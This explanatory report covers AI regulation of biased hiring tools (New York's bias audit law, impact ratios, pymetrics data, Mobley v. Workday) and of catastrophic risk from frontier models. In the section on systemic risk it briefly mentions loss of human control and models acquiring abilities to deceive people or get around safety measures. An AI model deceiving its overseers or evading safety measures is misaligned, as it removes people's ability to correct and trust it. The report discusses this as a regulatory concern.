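# Regulating AI for hiring discrimination and for catastrophic risk from frontier models

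## Two aims of AI regulation and the terms they use

AI regulation is the law that governs how companies build artificial intelligence and how organisations use it on people. Legislators in the United States and the European Union now pursue two aims with it. They want to catch harms to particular people, such as unfair rejection by hiring software, and to prevent very large harms from the most capable general models. The same model can fall under both aims.

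Suppose an employer receives 700 applications for a batch of similar jobs, 400 from men and 300 from women. It uses a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, to score each CV against the job description, and it interviews the 70 applicants with the highest scores. If 50 men and 20 women get interviews, the selection rate is 12.5 per cent for men and about 6.7 per cent for women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate, which gives about 0.53 for the women.

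Somebody else could open an account with the model's developer and ask the model to find weak points in a hospital's computer network and write code to exploit them. They wouldn't need a special product, because a general-purpose model that can read CVs can usually write code too.

In the hiring example, 30 women would have had interviews at equal rates, so about ten lost one. The ratio doesn't identify them, but they are among 280 people whom the employer turned down on a known day and whose names it has on file. Anyone with the records can check the calculation. Attacks with AI help also occur. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned review of the science, cites AI companies' own analyses of criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools in cyber operations. But an attack that shuts down several hospitals at once and kills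 people may never happen, so there are no victims to identify or records to check. If it did happen, it could do more damage than any number of bad rankings.

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. If a very bad attack would cause a billion dollars in losses, a yearly probability of one in 100 gives an expected loss of ten million dollars a year, and one in 10,000 gives a hundred thousand. Hardly anyone could defend one of those probabilities over the other, yet the choice determines whether an expensive precaution is worth having. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, draws on the legal scholar Julia Black to argue that some AI technologies present deep uncertainty more than risk, because nobody can calculate either the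 probability or the severity. That perhaps goes too far for network attacks, since tests and past incidents give an analyst some evidence, though not enough for a figure as precise as 0.53.

### Discrimination, developers and deployers

A concrete harm is an injury to identifiable people from a particular use of AI. In hiring, the law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. If an employer instructs the model to mark down everyone over fifty, it discriminates intentionally, and the instruction is good evidence of that. More likely, the employer gives no such instruction, but the model ranks applicants with unbroken careers higher, and fewer women have one because more of them stop work to raise children. American lawyers call this disparate impact, meaning that a practice looks neutral but its outcomes differ by group, and the applicant need not prove that anyone intended the difference.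 EU law has a closely related concept called indirect discrimination. Unequal outcomes are enough to start such a case, though the employer may still show that the job requires what the practice selects for. This matters when software does the ranking, because software has no intentions for a court to examine.

Researchers can produce the same kind of statistic for a model before any employer uses it. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports an audit of fourteen large language models, the text-producing models behind chatbots. The audit compared how each model scored otherwise comparable applicants whose names suggest they are Black or White, using 24,024 paired postings per model drawn from 6,007 real American job advertisements. The direction of the bias reversed between generations of models, and only one of the models favoured White-sounding names. An applicant's lawyer therefore can't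 assume which group a given model disadvantages, but can use the same calculation to find out.

An employer's own conduct, such as how it words a job advertisement, can also affect how a model rates candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes experiments in which six models that anyone can download acted as recruiters while the researchers varied the wording of the advertisement. "Agentic" wording, which stresses drive and assertiveness, lowered the models' recommendation scores for female candidates, and "communal" wording, which stresses cooperation, partly reversed this penalty. Wording that hints at who is unwelcome without naming them had a larger effect, lowering the scores of non-White candidates. A further experiment traced the effects mainly to an explicit label for the candidate's demographic group. Many real CVs carry no such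 label, so the effect in ordinary recruitment may well be smaller.

Together, the two studies leave open who should be held responsible for a biased ranking. The audit suggests it should be whoever built the model, because different models treated comparable applicants in opposite ways. But in the experiments with advertisements, the employer's choice of words changed the scores, which is a reason to hold the employer responsible.

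Legislators divide companies into developers, which build an AI model or system, and deployers, which use it on people. The EU calls developers "providers". A model is the trained program itself, and a system is the product built around it, including the applicant database, settings and interface. An employer usually rents ranking software from a vendor, which has built it on a model from a large AI laboratory. The laboratory is then the developer of the model, the vendor is the developer of the system, and the employer, probably the only one of the three the applicant has heard of, is the deployer.

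### Frontier models and training compute

In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues describe frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds today's most advanced AI. A model can therefore stop being frontier AI without changing, because a better one appears. This description suits a scientific review, but a company planning a new model wants to know beforehand whether the law will cover it.

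Most frontier laws therefore rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. These are counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado's commentary for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, gives the thresholds as more than 10^26 operations in California, New York and Illinois, and 10^25 in the EU. In the EU, a model above the threshold is presumed to be covered, but its developer may rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. A single chip doing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, so developers run tens of thousands of chips at once and reach it in weeks or months.

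Compute is a flawed measure of danger, and Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for the thresholds. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations. They can also train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation, and pass on much of its ability with a fraction of the compute. Newer reasoning models do a large share of their computing when they answer a question, and a count of training operations does not include this. More models also exceed the threshold every year. Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first to pass 10^26 operations, and the research organisation Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

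Maldonado proposes that a federal body define the frontier by capability and revise the definition regularly. This is attractive but requires reliable tests of what a model can do, and Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release often fail to predict behaviour in real use. A developer can at least estimate compute before training starts, without running experiments in hacking or weapons design.

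None of this makes a difference to the women in the example, because a small, old model or a spreadsheet formula could produce the same ratio of 0.53. The amount of computing that went into the ranking is irrelevant under discrimination law, but it determines whether a frontier law applies.

### Catastrophic risk and the several meanings of systemic risk

American state laws on frontier models target catastrophic risk. California's law, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses the term for a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. An attack that closes one clinic for a week is a serious crime but falls far short of this threshold.

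The European term is "systemic risk", which readers can badly misunderstand because its meaning varies between documents. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) compares three uses of the phrase in regulation alone. Financial regulators have precise technical definitions. The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, lists categories of systemic risk but does not define the term. The AI Act uses it to mean, in short, large-scale harm specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

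Scientists use the phrase for something close to the opposite. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, the first full edition of the review, applied it to broad social effects of deploying AI that go beyond the capabilities of any individual model. The effects on the list were labour-market disruption, the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries, market concentration, environmental damage, loss of privacy and copyright infringement. The 2026 edition kept the general sense and shortened the list to labour markets and human autonomy. Both editions warn that the EU means something else. The same harm therefore changes its label from one document to the next:

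| Harm | Bengio, 2025 edition | Bengio and colleagues, 2026 edition | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses across an economy | Systemic risk | Systemic risk | Not among the examples of systemic risk |
| Biased ranking of job applicants | Malfunction | Outside the scope | High-risk use; bias is also an example of systemic risk |
| Help with a large network attack | Malicious use | Malicious use | Systemic risk |
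| Loss of human control over AI | Malfunction | Malfunction | Systemic risk |

Bias is deliberately listed under both aims. The AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk because of what employers use it for. But the Act's preamble (European Commission, *Recital 110*) also includes harmful bias and discrimination among the dangers of general-purpose models, in the same sentence as weapons development and offensive hacking. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) accordingly made bias one of four categories when it sorted the Act's systemic risks for a survey of experts. A recital helps to interpret a law but imposes no duty of its own. According to Maldonado, the EU's later code of practice, which developers follow as guidance, leaves out bias and covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control and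 harmful manipulation.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses an example much like the one above, in which a system that evaluates job candidates is high-risk, while the model underneath it may pose systemic risk even during training, as it acquires abilities that could help it deceive people or get around safety measures. The systemic risk would exist even if the laboratory never sold the model to anyone in recruitment.

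### Rules before harm and liability after it

Laws on either danger can apply before or after harm occurs. A rule that applies before harm requires a company to take a certain step, and a company that skips it breaks the law even if no one is harmed. An employer might have to test its ranking software for unequal selection rates before using it, and a laboratory might have to test whether its model can break into networks and publish how it will respond. One such rule is the EU's requirement for a conformity assessment, a check that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements before it goes on the market.

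Liability lets people seek compensation after they have been harmed. A woman who missed an interview can sue the employer or the software vendor, using selection rates as evidence. The hospital could also sue, but causation would be harder to prove because a criminal chose to attack and might have succeeded without the model. The prospect of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to test early. That incentive depends on someone surviving to sue and on the defendant having enough money to pay. Both conditions normally hold for a missed interview, but neither is certain for a disaster with thousands of victims.

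Recent laws, lawsuits and experiments bear on three questions. The first is what each aim amounts to once a legislature has written it into law and a regulator or court has had to apply it. The second is why discrimination rules mostly apply to the use of a system and frontier laws to the model and its developer. The third is whether a legislature can sensibly act against a danger before anyone can measure it. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the evidence dilemma, in which early rules may turn out to be useless or harmful and late ones may come after the damage.

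## New York City's bias audit law and the measurement of hiring discrimination

New York City was the first jurisdiction to make employers publish impact ratios for hiring software. *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to screen applicants with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for unequal outcomes within the past year. The city council passed the law in November 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) then revised its draft rules twice and began enforcing the law in July 2023.

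### Covered tools and employers' duties

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence to produce a score, ranking, category or recommendation about an applicant. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under DCWP's narrow interpretation of that phrase, the law covers an employer only if it relies on the output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on human judgment or other evidence.

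The law doesn't apply to an employer that gives a model's score 40 per cent of the weight and a recruiter's reading of the CV 60 per cent. If the employer splits that 60 per cent equally between the recruiter's reading and a written test, the law does apply, because the score is now the heaviest criterion, although the software's influence hasn't changed.

The law has other gaps. It covers a tool only if a computer chose at least some of the inputs or their weights, so a formula that a recruiter typed into a spreadsheet is exempt even if it disadvantages women just as much. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the agency's list of frequently asked questions, also exempts software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job. The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it would miss an employer that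 marks down everyone over fifty, although age is central to *Mobley v. Workday*, in which rejected applicants are suing a software vendor.

An employer covered by the law needs a new audit every year. The auditor must not have worked on the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary on its website with the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must include instructions for requesting an alternative selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

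New York makes the employer answer for a biased ranking. DCWP states that the vendor is not responsible for the audit, though a vendor may commission one and share it with its customers. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, explain this choice partly by jurisdiction, since a city can regulate employers within its borders but not developers based elsewhere. But they note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has access to the model's inner workings or training data. The rules do little to help. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that they let the auditor decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

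The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, so Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year.

### Selection rates, impact ratios and chance

When a tool decides who advances, the auditor calculates two figures for each group:

selection rate = applicants in the group who advance ÷ all applicants in the group

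impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

Suppose the employer from the earlier example, with 400 male and 300 female applicants, had advanced 186 people instead of 70. If 120 were men and 66 were women, the selection rates would be 30 and 22 per cent, and the women's impact ratio would be 0.73. That is below the four-fifths guideline, a rule of thumb in American employment law under which a ratio below 0.8 may indicate disparate impact and justifies a closer look. Advancing six more women would have brought the ratio to exactly 0.8.

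Because so few people separate the two results, it matters whether the gap could be luck. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, follow federal guidance and treat a gap as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap also passes a two-proportion test. The test starts from the assumption that sex makes no difference, in which case the best estimate of everyone's chance of advancing is 186 out of 700, or 26.6 per cent. It then compares the observed gap with the gap that chance typically produces in groups of this size:

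z = (0.30 − 0.22) ÷ √[0.266 × 0.734 × (1/400 + 1/300)] ≈ 2.4

Chance alone would typically separate the two rates by about 3.4 percentage points, and the observed gap of eight points is about 2.4 times that. The usual cut-off for statistical significance is 1.96 times, which chance exceeds, in one direction or the other, about one time in twenty. With the same rates and the same mix of men and women, about 480 applicants would be enough to reach the cut-off. A large employer can receive that many applications for a single vacancy, but no one could collect a sample of catastrophes that large.

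The ratio and the test measure different things, as a few invented cases make clear:

| Applicants | Advanced | Impact ratio for women | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 men, 300 women | 120 men, 66 women | 0.73 | 2.4 |
| 100 men, 50 women | 30 men, 11 women | 0.73 | 1.0 |
| 40,000 men, 30,000 women | 12,000 men, 8,550 women | 0.95 | 4.3 |

The ratio is just as low with 150 applicants as with 700, but chance could easily explain it. With 70,000 applicants, chance is a very poor explanation for the gap, yet the ratio is well above 0.8. Local Law 144 requires only the ratio. DCWP has set no standard of statistical significance and leaves the auditor to judge whether there is enough data.

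This causes trouble in small groups, because the auditor has to calculate ratios for combinations of sex and race as well as for each separately. In a sample audit in the City of New York's rules, men and women advance at almost the same rate, but Native American women have a ratio of 0.789. Seven of the 17 advanced. If one more had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules let an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, as these women do. That is statistically sensible, but it means the smallest groups may have no impact ratio.

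A small group can distort everyone else's figures too. Another of the city's samples scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". One of the two groups with the highest rate consists of four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, three of whom scored well. Four people are 2.4 per cent of the sample, so the auditor must include them. If the fourth man had also scored well, the highest rate would have been 100 per cent instead of 75, and every other group's ratio would have dropped by about a quarter.

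The culture-fit sample uses the scoring rate, which applies when a tool gives out scores and does not itself select anyone:

scoring rate = applicants in the group who score above the median of the whole sample ÷ all applicants in the group

The impact ratio is then the group's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate. This measure is convenient because the auditor doesn't have to know the employer's cutoff score. But employers rarely interview the whole top half of applicants. In the original example, the employer interviews the 70 best-scoring applicants out of 700, 50 men and 20 women. Even so, 200 of the 400 men and 150 of the 300 women could well have scored above the median. Both scoring rates would then be 50 per cent and the published impact ratio would be 1.00, while the ratio of interview rates was 0.53.

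### The absence of a pass mark

Local Law 144 requires no further action, whatever the ratio. Asian women have a ratio of 0.33 in the culture-fit sample, and an employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool without violating this law. According to Wright and colleagues, the reasoning behind this design is that applicants can avoid employers whose tools treat them badly, and that employers and vendors will want fairer tools if the figures are public. This can only work if job seekers find the audit, understand it and are able to apply elsewhere.

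DCWP reminds employers that other laws against discrimination still apply, and it refers complaints about discrimination itself to the city's Commission on Human Rights. An employer's legal risk from a low ratio now depends on who enforces those laws. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* describes a presidential order of April 2025 that told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. That December, New York State wrote disparate impact expressly into its Human Rights Law, largely confirming what its courts already accepted. An applicant's lawyer in Manhattan could therefore take considerable interest in a published ratio of 0.6 even if a federal agency took little.

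### What pooled records conceal

DCWP lets an auditor combine the records of many employers that use the same tool, even if those employers were hiring for different kinds of jobs. Data that Bommasani and colleagues obtained from the vendor pymetrics suggest this is a serious weakness.

Applicants to pymetrics's clients play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model then recommends applicants who play like those employees. The researchers studied about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The records end before New York began enforcing its law, so they can't show whether the law changed anything, but they can be used to test the law's method.

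In the combined records, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of White applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Every other racial group also had a ratio above 0.8, and researchers from pymetrics had earlier reached the same result. But Bommasani and colleagues also examined each position separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 had a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap. After a standard correction for the false positives expected from running hundreds of tests, 10.6 per cent of the positions, about 82, still showed adverse impact.

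About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to these positions. Had the models recommended Black applicants there at the same rate as the most favoured group, another 11,513 applications would have been recommended. Totals can hide this kind of disparity. In the paper's hypothetical example, a vendor that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses could still have equal combined selection rates for men and women.

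Their figures probably understate the problem, because more than 60 per cent of applicants did not report belonging to one of the four racial groups the study compared. An auditor in New York would face the same gap and could not fill it with estimates, because DCWP forbids the use of inferred race or sex. The ban is reasonable because software that infers race from names makes mistakes, but it means that an audit describes only the applicants who chose to answer. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), written at the audit company Eticas, also lists data reliability and demographic inclusiveness among the difficulties encountered in automating these audits.

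Some harms would not appear in an impact ratio even with complete data. If a vendor's software rejects the same people everywhere, but at equal rates for men and women and for all races, every impact ratio is 1.00. Of the people who applied to ten pymetrics positions, 4 per cent were recommended for none, more than independent decisions would produce. One cause is that pymetrics stores the results of the games and reuses them for 330 days, so similar models keep scoring the same performance. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which Kline and colleagues had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, and found that the rate of rejection by every employer was about what independent decisions would produce.

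The ratio also does not show whether a tool picks people who can do the job. Choosing applicants by lottery would pass the audit in any large sample. Critics have questioned whether game scores predict success at work, and the pymetrics study was not meant to settle that question. The city's audit therefore gives no evidence for or against an employer's legal defence that the job requires what the tool selects for.

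### Experiments that change the name on a CV

An impact ratio compares different people, who may differ in experience, schooling or how early they applied, so it can show that women did worse but not why. To isolate one cause, researchers submit the same CV more than once and change only the name. If the results differ consistently, the name must be responsible. According to Bommasani and colleagues, Kline and colleagues used this method to test human recruiters and whatever software the companies used, and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in about 7 per cent of positions.

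Language models suit this method well because a researcher can test one on thousands of pairs in an afternoon. Pairs are also unusually informative. Suppose a model assesses 1,000 CVs, each once under a White-sounding name and once under a Black-sounding one. In 900 cases both versions get the same result, which provides no information about bias. In the other 100, only one version gets an interview, the one with the White-sounding name 65 times and the one with the Black-sounding name 35 times. If names made no difference, the split would be close to 50 and 50. The test statistic is z = (65 − 35) ÷ √100 = 3, well above the usual cut-off for statistical significance, even though interview rates differ by only three percentage points. In ordinary records, with 1,000 different people in each group and about a quarter of them advancing, the same gap would give a z of only about 1.5.

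Even a precise measurement of bias applies only to one model at one time, because the direction of bias can reverse between generations, as it did in the audit of fourteen models described earlier. A yearly audit is poorly suited to this, since New York's rules count the year from the date of the audit, not from the last change to the software, and a vendor might replace the language model inside its product several times before the next audit. A ratio measured in January may not describe the tool in use in June.

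Results also depend on how the researcher sets up the test. Names suggest class, age and immigration history as well as race, so tests that use different lists of "Black" names can measure somewhat different things. The form of the question matters too. A model that scores candidates out of 100 might rate one name two points lower than another, but accept both if asked only whether each candidate deserves an interview. The yes-or-no question would not detect the bias, yet those two points could decide who is selected if an employer took only the top-scoring tenth.

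The wording of the job advertisement can also change the scores, as the experiments in the previous section showed. A researcher who tests a model only with bland advertisements may therefore miss a bias that would appear with other wording.

Experiments that vary the name on a CV and audits of selection rates can disagree without either being wrong. A model may treat Emily and Jamal identically on identical CVs but mark down career breaks, and women will then have a low impact ratio although the experiment finds no difference between names. The pymetrics games contained no names and still produced adverse impact. Conversely, if a firm's Black applicants are better qualified on average, a model could penalise their names and still select them at the same rate as everyone else. New York's audit would then show no disparity, even though each of those applicants would have a legitimate complaint.

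### Compliance and enforcement

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues checked whether employers were complying with the law. They had 155 student investigators act as job seekers and search for the audit reports and notices of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices from 13 (about 3 per cent).

The authors are careful not to conclude that the 95 per cent of employers without a visible audit report were breaking the law. A company without a report may use no automated tool, or may have decided that its recruiters give the score too little weight for the law to apply. It may have sent its notices by email, or put the audit on a page that nobody can find. Or it may be ignoring the law. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, because employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them and need not publish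 their reasons. The authors call this "null compliance". As a result, researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

Nearly all the audits that the students found reported ratios above 0.8, but this is very weak evidence about hiring tools in general. An employer that gets a ratio of 0.6 can publish it and give evidence to anyone who wants to sue. It can also withhold the report and risk a modest fine, or reduce the weight of the score until the law no longer applies. Given these choices, one would expect employers to publish mostly good results, even if half the tools in the city were below the guideline.

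The New York State Comptroller then audited the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was advised to complain to the employer allegedly breaking the law. The city received very few real complaints in those two years, but this is poor evidence that applicants were content, because the hotline handled the test calls so badly.

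The Comptroller's staff also repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies that had published bias audits. DCWP had identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, which DCWP has not confirmed. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Both reviews left out employers that had published nothing, so they covered only companies that had made some effort to comply.

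DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and get more help from the city's technology office. But it declined to investigate why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors found. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm advises employers on bias audits, still expect stricter enforcement.

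Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller concluded that the agency may do so but rarely does. The Comptroller's reading seems better, since DCWP did check 32 companies on its own initiative. The agency's commissioner can also issue subpoenas, according to *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), an account from late November by the law firm WilmerHale.

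By then DCWP had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help it build cases. The mayor planned to add 71 posts to a staff of 450. In the autumn the agency warned companies about harmful uses of algorithms on workers, and it proposed a rule that would stop firms from blaming their technology for violations of consumer law. Its largest settlement of the year was $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash, in a case about pay. The same staff could check bias audits, but employers would still decide whether they needed one.

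Illinois and Connecticut have since passed laws that do not require an audit. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes the Illinois law, in force since January 2026, which prohibits employers from using AI with a discriminatory effect and requires them to notify employees that they use it. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, also relies on notices, and it allows evidence of anti-bias testing to be considered when someone alleges discrimination. An applicant in Chicago can therefore invoke a prohibition that Local Law 144 lacks, but she has no published ratio to start from and would first have to get the selection rates from the employer. Bommasani and colleagues got selection rates through a data agreement with pymetrics, and they want lawmakers to give independent researchers more access of this kind. In New York City, Illinois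 and Connecticut, employers and their vendors still hold the records needed to measure hiring discrimination.

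## Mobley v. Workday: discrimination law applied to a software vendor

A lawsuit can force employers and vendors to hand over records they would otherwise keep private. In *Mobley v. Workday*, rejected applicants are suing Workday, which supplies recruitment software to employers across the United States. Derek Mobley filed the case in federal court in San Francisco in February 2023. By November 2026, no court had decided whether Workday's software discriminates, and most rulings had concerned who may sue whom, and for what.

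### Mobley's claims and the vendor's liability

Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard Enterprise much like the one he was already doing there as a contractor. He alleges that Workday's tools learned from biased data and could infer his race and age from his 1995 degree from a historically Black college. He also objects to personality tests on which people with depression may do worse, and to the use of pymetrics, the vendor whose games and models Bommasani and colleagues studied.

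The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024. According to the law firm Proskauer (2024), the court found that one man's experience was not enough to show a broad disparity. Mobley added detail, and that July Judge Rita Lin let his disparate-impact claims proceed (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024).

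Workday argued that federal discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, and that a software vendor is neither. Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, since Mobley had not plausibly alleged that it finds candidates for employers. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. She held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether software or people do the work.

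At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor whose tool secretly rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers don't know, so they can't be liable for intentional discrimination, and if the law doesn't cover the vendor, nobody is. She distinguished this from an employer that uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty, where the employer chooses the criterion and the spreadsheet's seller has no part in the decision.

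New York City's audit law puts the duty on the employer, while Mobley is suing only the vendor. Suing the vendor helps someone rejected by 100 companies, who would find it hard to sue them all. But other courts need not follow Lin's ruling, because she is a trial judge, and at this stage she had to assume Mobley's factual allegations were true.

The judge dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley argued that Workday knew about the unequal effects of its tools, but knowing about an effect isn't the same as intending it. The case has depended on disparate impact ever since.

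### The steps of a disparate-impact claim

First, the applicant has to show a significant disparity, identify a practice and show that it causes the disparity. In the example with 70 interviews, chance would seldom produce the gap between the men's and women's rates (z ≈ 2.5). The practice is the model's ranking. The women's expert could rerun the model on the same CVs with the career breaks removed. If most of the gap disappeared, that would be strong evidence of causation.

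The employer can then justify the practice. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race and sex, it must prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. This employer might show that people with recent, unbroken experience make fewer mistakes in their first year. Showing that the model picks the same CVs as the firm's recruiters would be much less convincing, because the recruiters may have the same bias.

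Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by pointing to an alternative that meets the same need with a smaller disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt. This step may be easier with software than it was with written exams or human recruiters, because an expert can change the weight on career breaks, rescore all 700 CVs and check whether the women's impact ratio rises without the selection getting worse.

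Employers can defend themselves more easily under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. They need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and the applicant can't win by pointing to a better alternative. An employer that wants recent experience with a particular programming language could probably defend that preference even if it excludes many older people. A vendor may find this kind of defence harder, because one tool ranks applicants for thousands of jobs, and a skill that matters for one job may be irrelevant to another.

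Mobley's case has not reached the stage where an employer must justify its screening. In 2024 Lin asked only whether he had plausibly alleged a disparity and its cause, and she treated his rejections as comparable to one employer rejecting more than a hundred similar applicants. That comparison was generous to Mobley, because if an applicant typically has a 2 per cent chance of passing the first screening, about 13 per cent of people who apply for 100 jobs will fail every time without any discrimination. His applications also shared one work history, and something in it unrelated to race or age could explain the results. His rejections justified a search for better evidence, but they would prove little at trial.

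### The collective of applicants aged 40 and over

In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a collective, a group of people who choose to join the same lawsuit. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) defines it as people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Applicants were denied a recommendation if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and the software either passed the result to the employer or rejected them automatically.

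Workday objected that it doesn't recommend anyone. But one of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Judge Lin thought that a "low" rating could count as a denied recommendation and told the two sides to work out which ratings should count.

Members of the collective don't have to show that they would have got the job, because Lin identified the injury as having to compete on unequal terms. That injury is enough to ask for an order stopping the practice, though a claim for money may require more. Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period and that hundreds of millions of people might be eligible to join. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to leave people uninformed. More than 15,000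 people had joined by October 2026, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

She also accepted that the software might affect older applicants more at some employers than at others, but reasoned that statistics can show the net effect of a common system. Relying on the net effect could hurt the applicants if Workday's tools resemble those of pymetrics, where adverse impact at particular positions did not show up in the combined records. An expert would then find the harm only by examining positions separately, which would let Workday argue that the claims don't belong in one case.

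### The rulings of 2026 and the dispute over evidence

Early in 2026 Workday argued that the age discrimination law protects employees, but not job applicants, against disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have taken that view. Lin rejected the argument on 6 March. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, calls Workday's arguments "sketchy" and points to decades of decisions and regulations that favor applicants. "Sketchy" seems too dismissive of a position that two appeals courts have adopted. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately to the Ninth Circuit, according to Law360's case page, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

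On 22 June she ruled that California's discrimination law can protect applicants who live elsewhere. The applicants had alleged that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. She also let one applicant argue that the software detects disability through proxies, such as gaps in employment history, as CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools* reports.

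Workday says publicly that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they don't harm protected groups, and the applicants asked for the data from those tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that a magistrate judge refused the request on 29 May because Workday's lawyers had curated the data and attorney-client privilege protected it. The applicants therefore can't check Workday's claim against the company's own results. The ruling also gives other vendors a reason to run their bias tests through lawyers, which is the opposite of what New York City wanted when it required employers to publish audits.

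In September the applicants asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability, which people normally belong to without signing up. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked her to dissolve the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings, which present only Workday's side. The filings show how hard it is to prove discrimination even when the records exist.

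To sue, an applicant first has to know that software assessed her. Mobley inferred it from rejections that arrived in the middle of the night, but most people get no such clue, and CNA cites this as one reason few applicants have sued. Workday now argues there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. Workday could check much of this in its own systems. In 2025 it acknowledged that it can see which customers have turned on AI features and, with a customer's consent, look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score.

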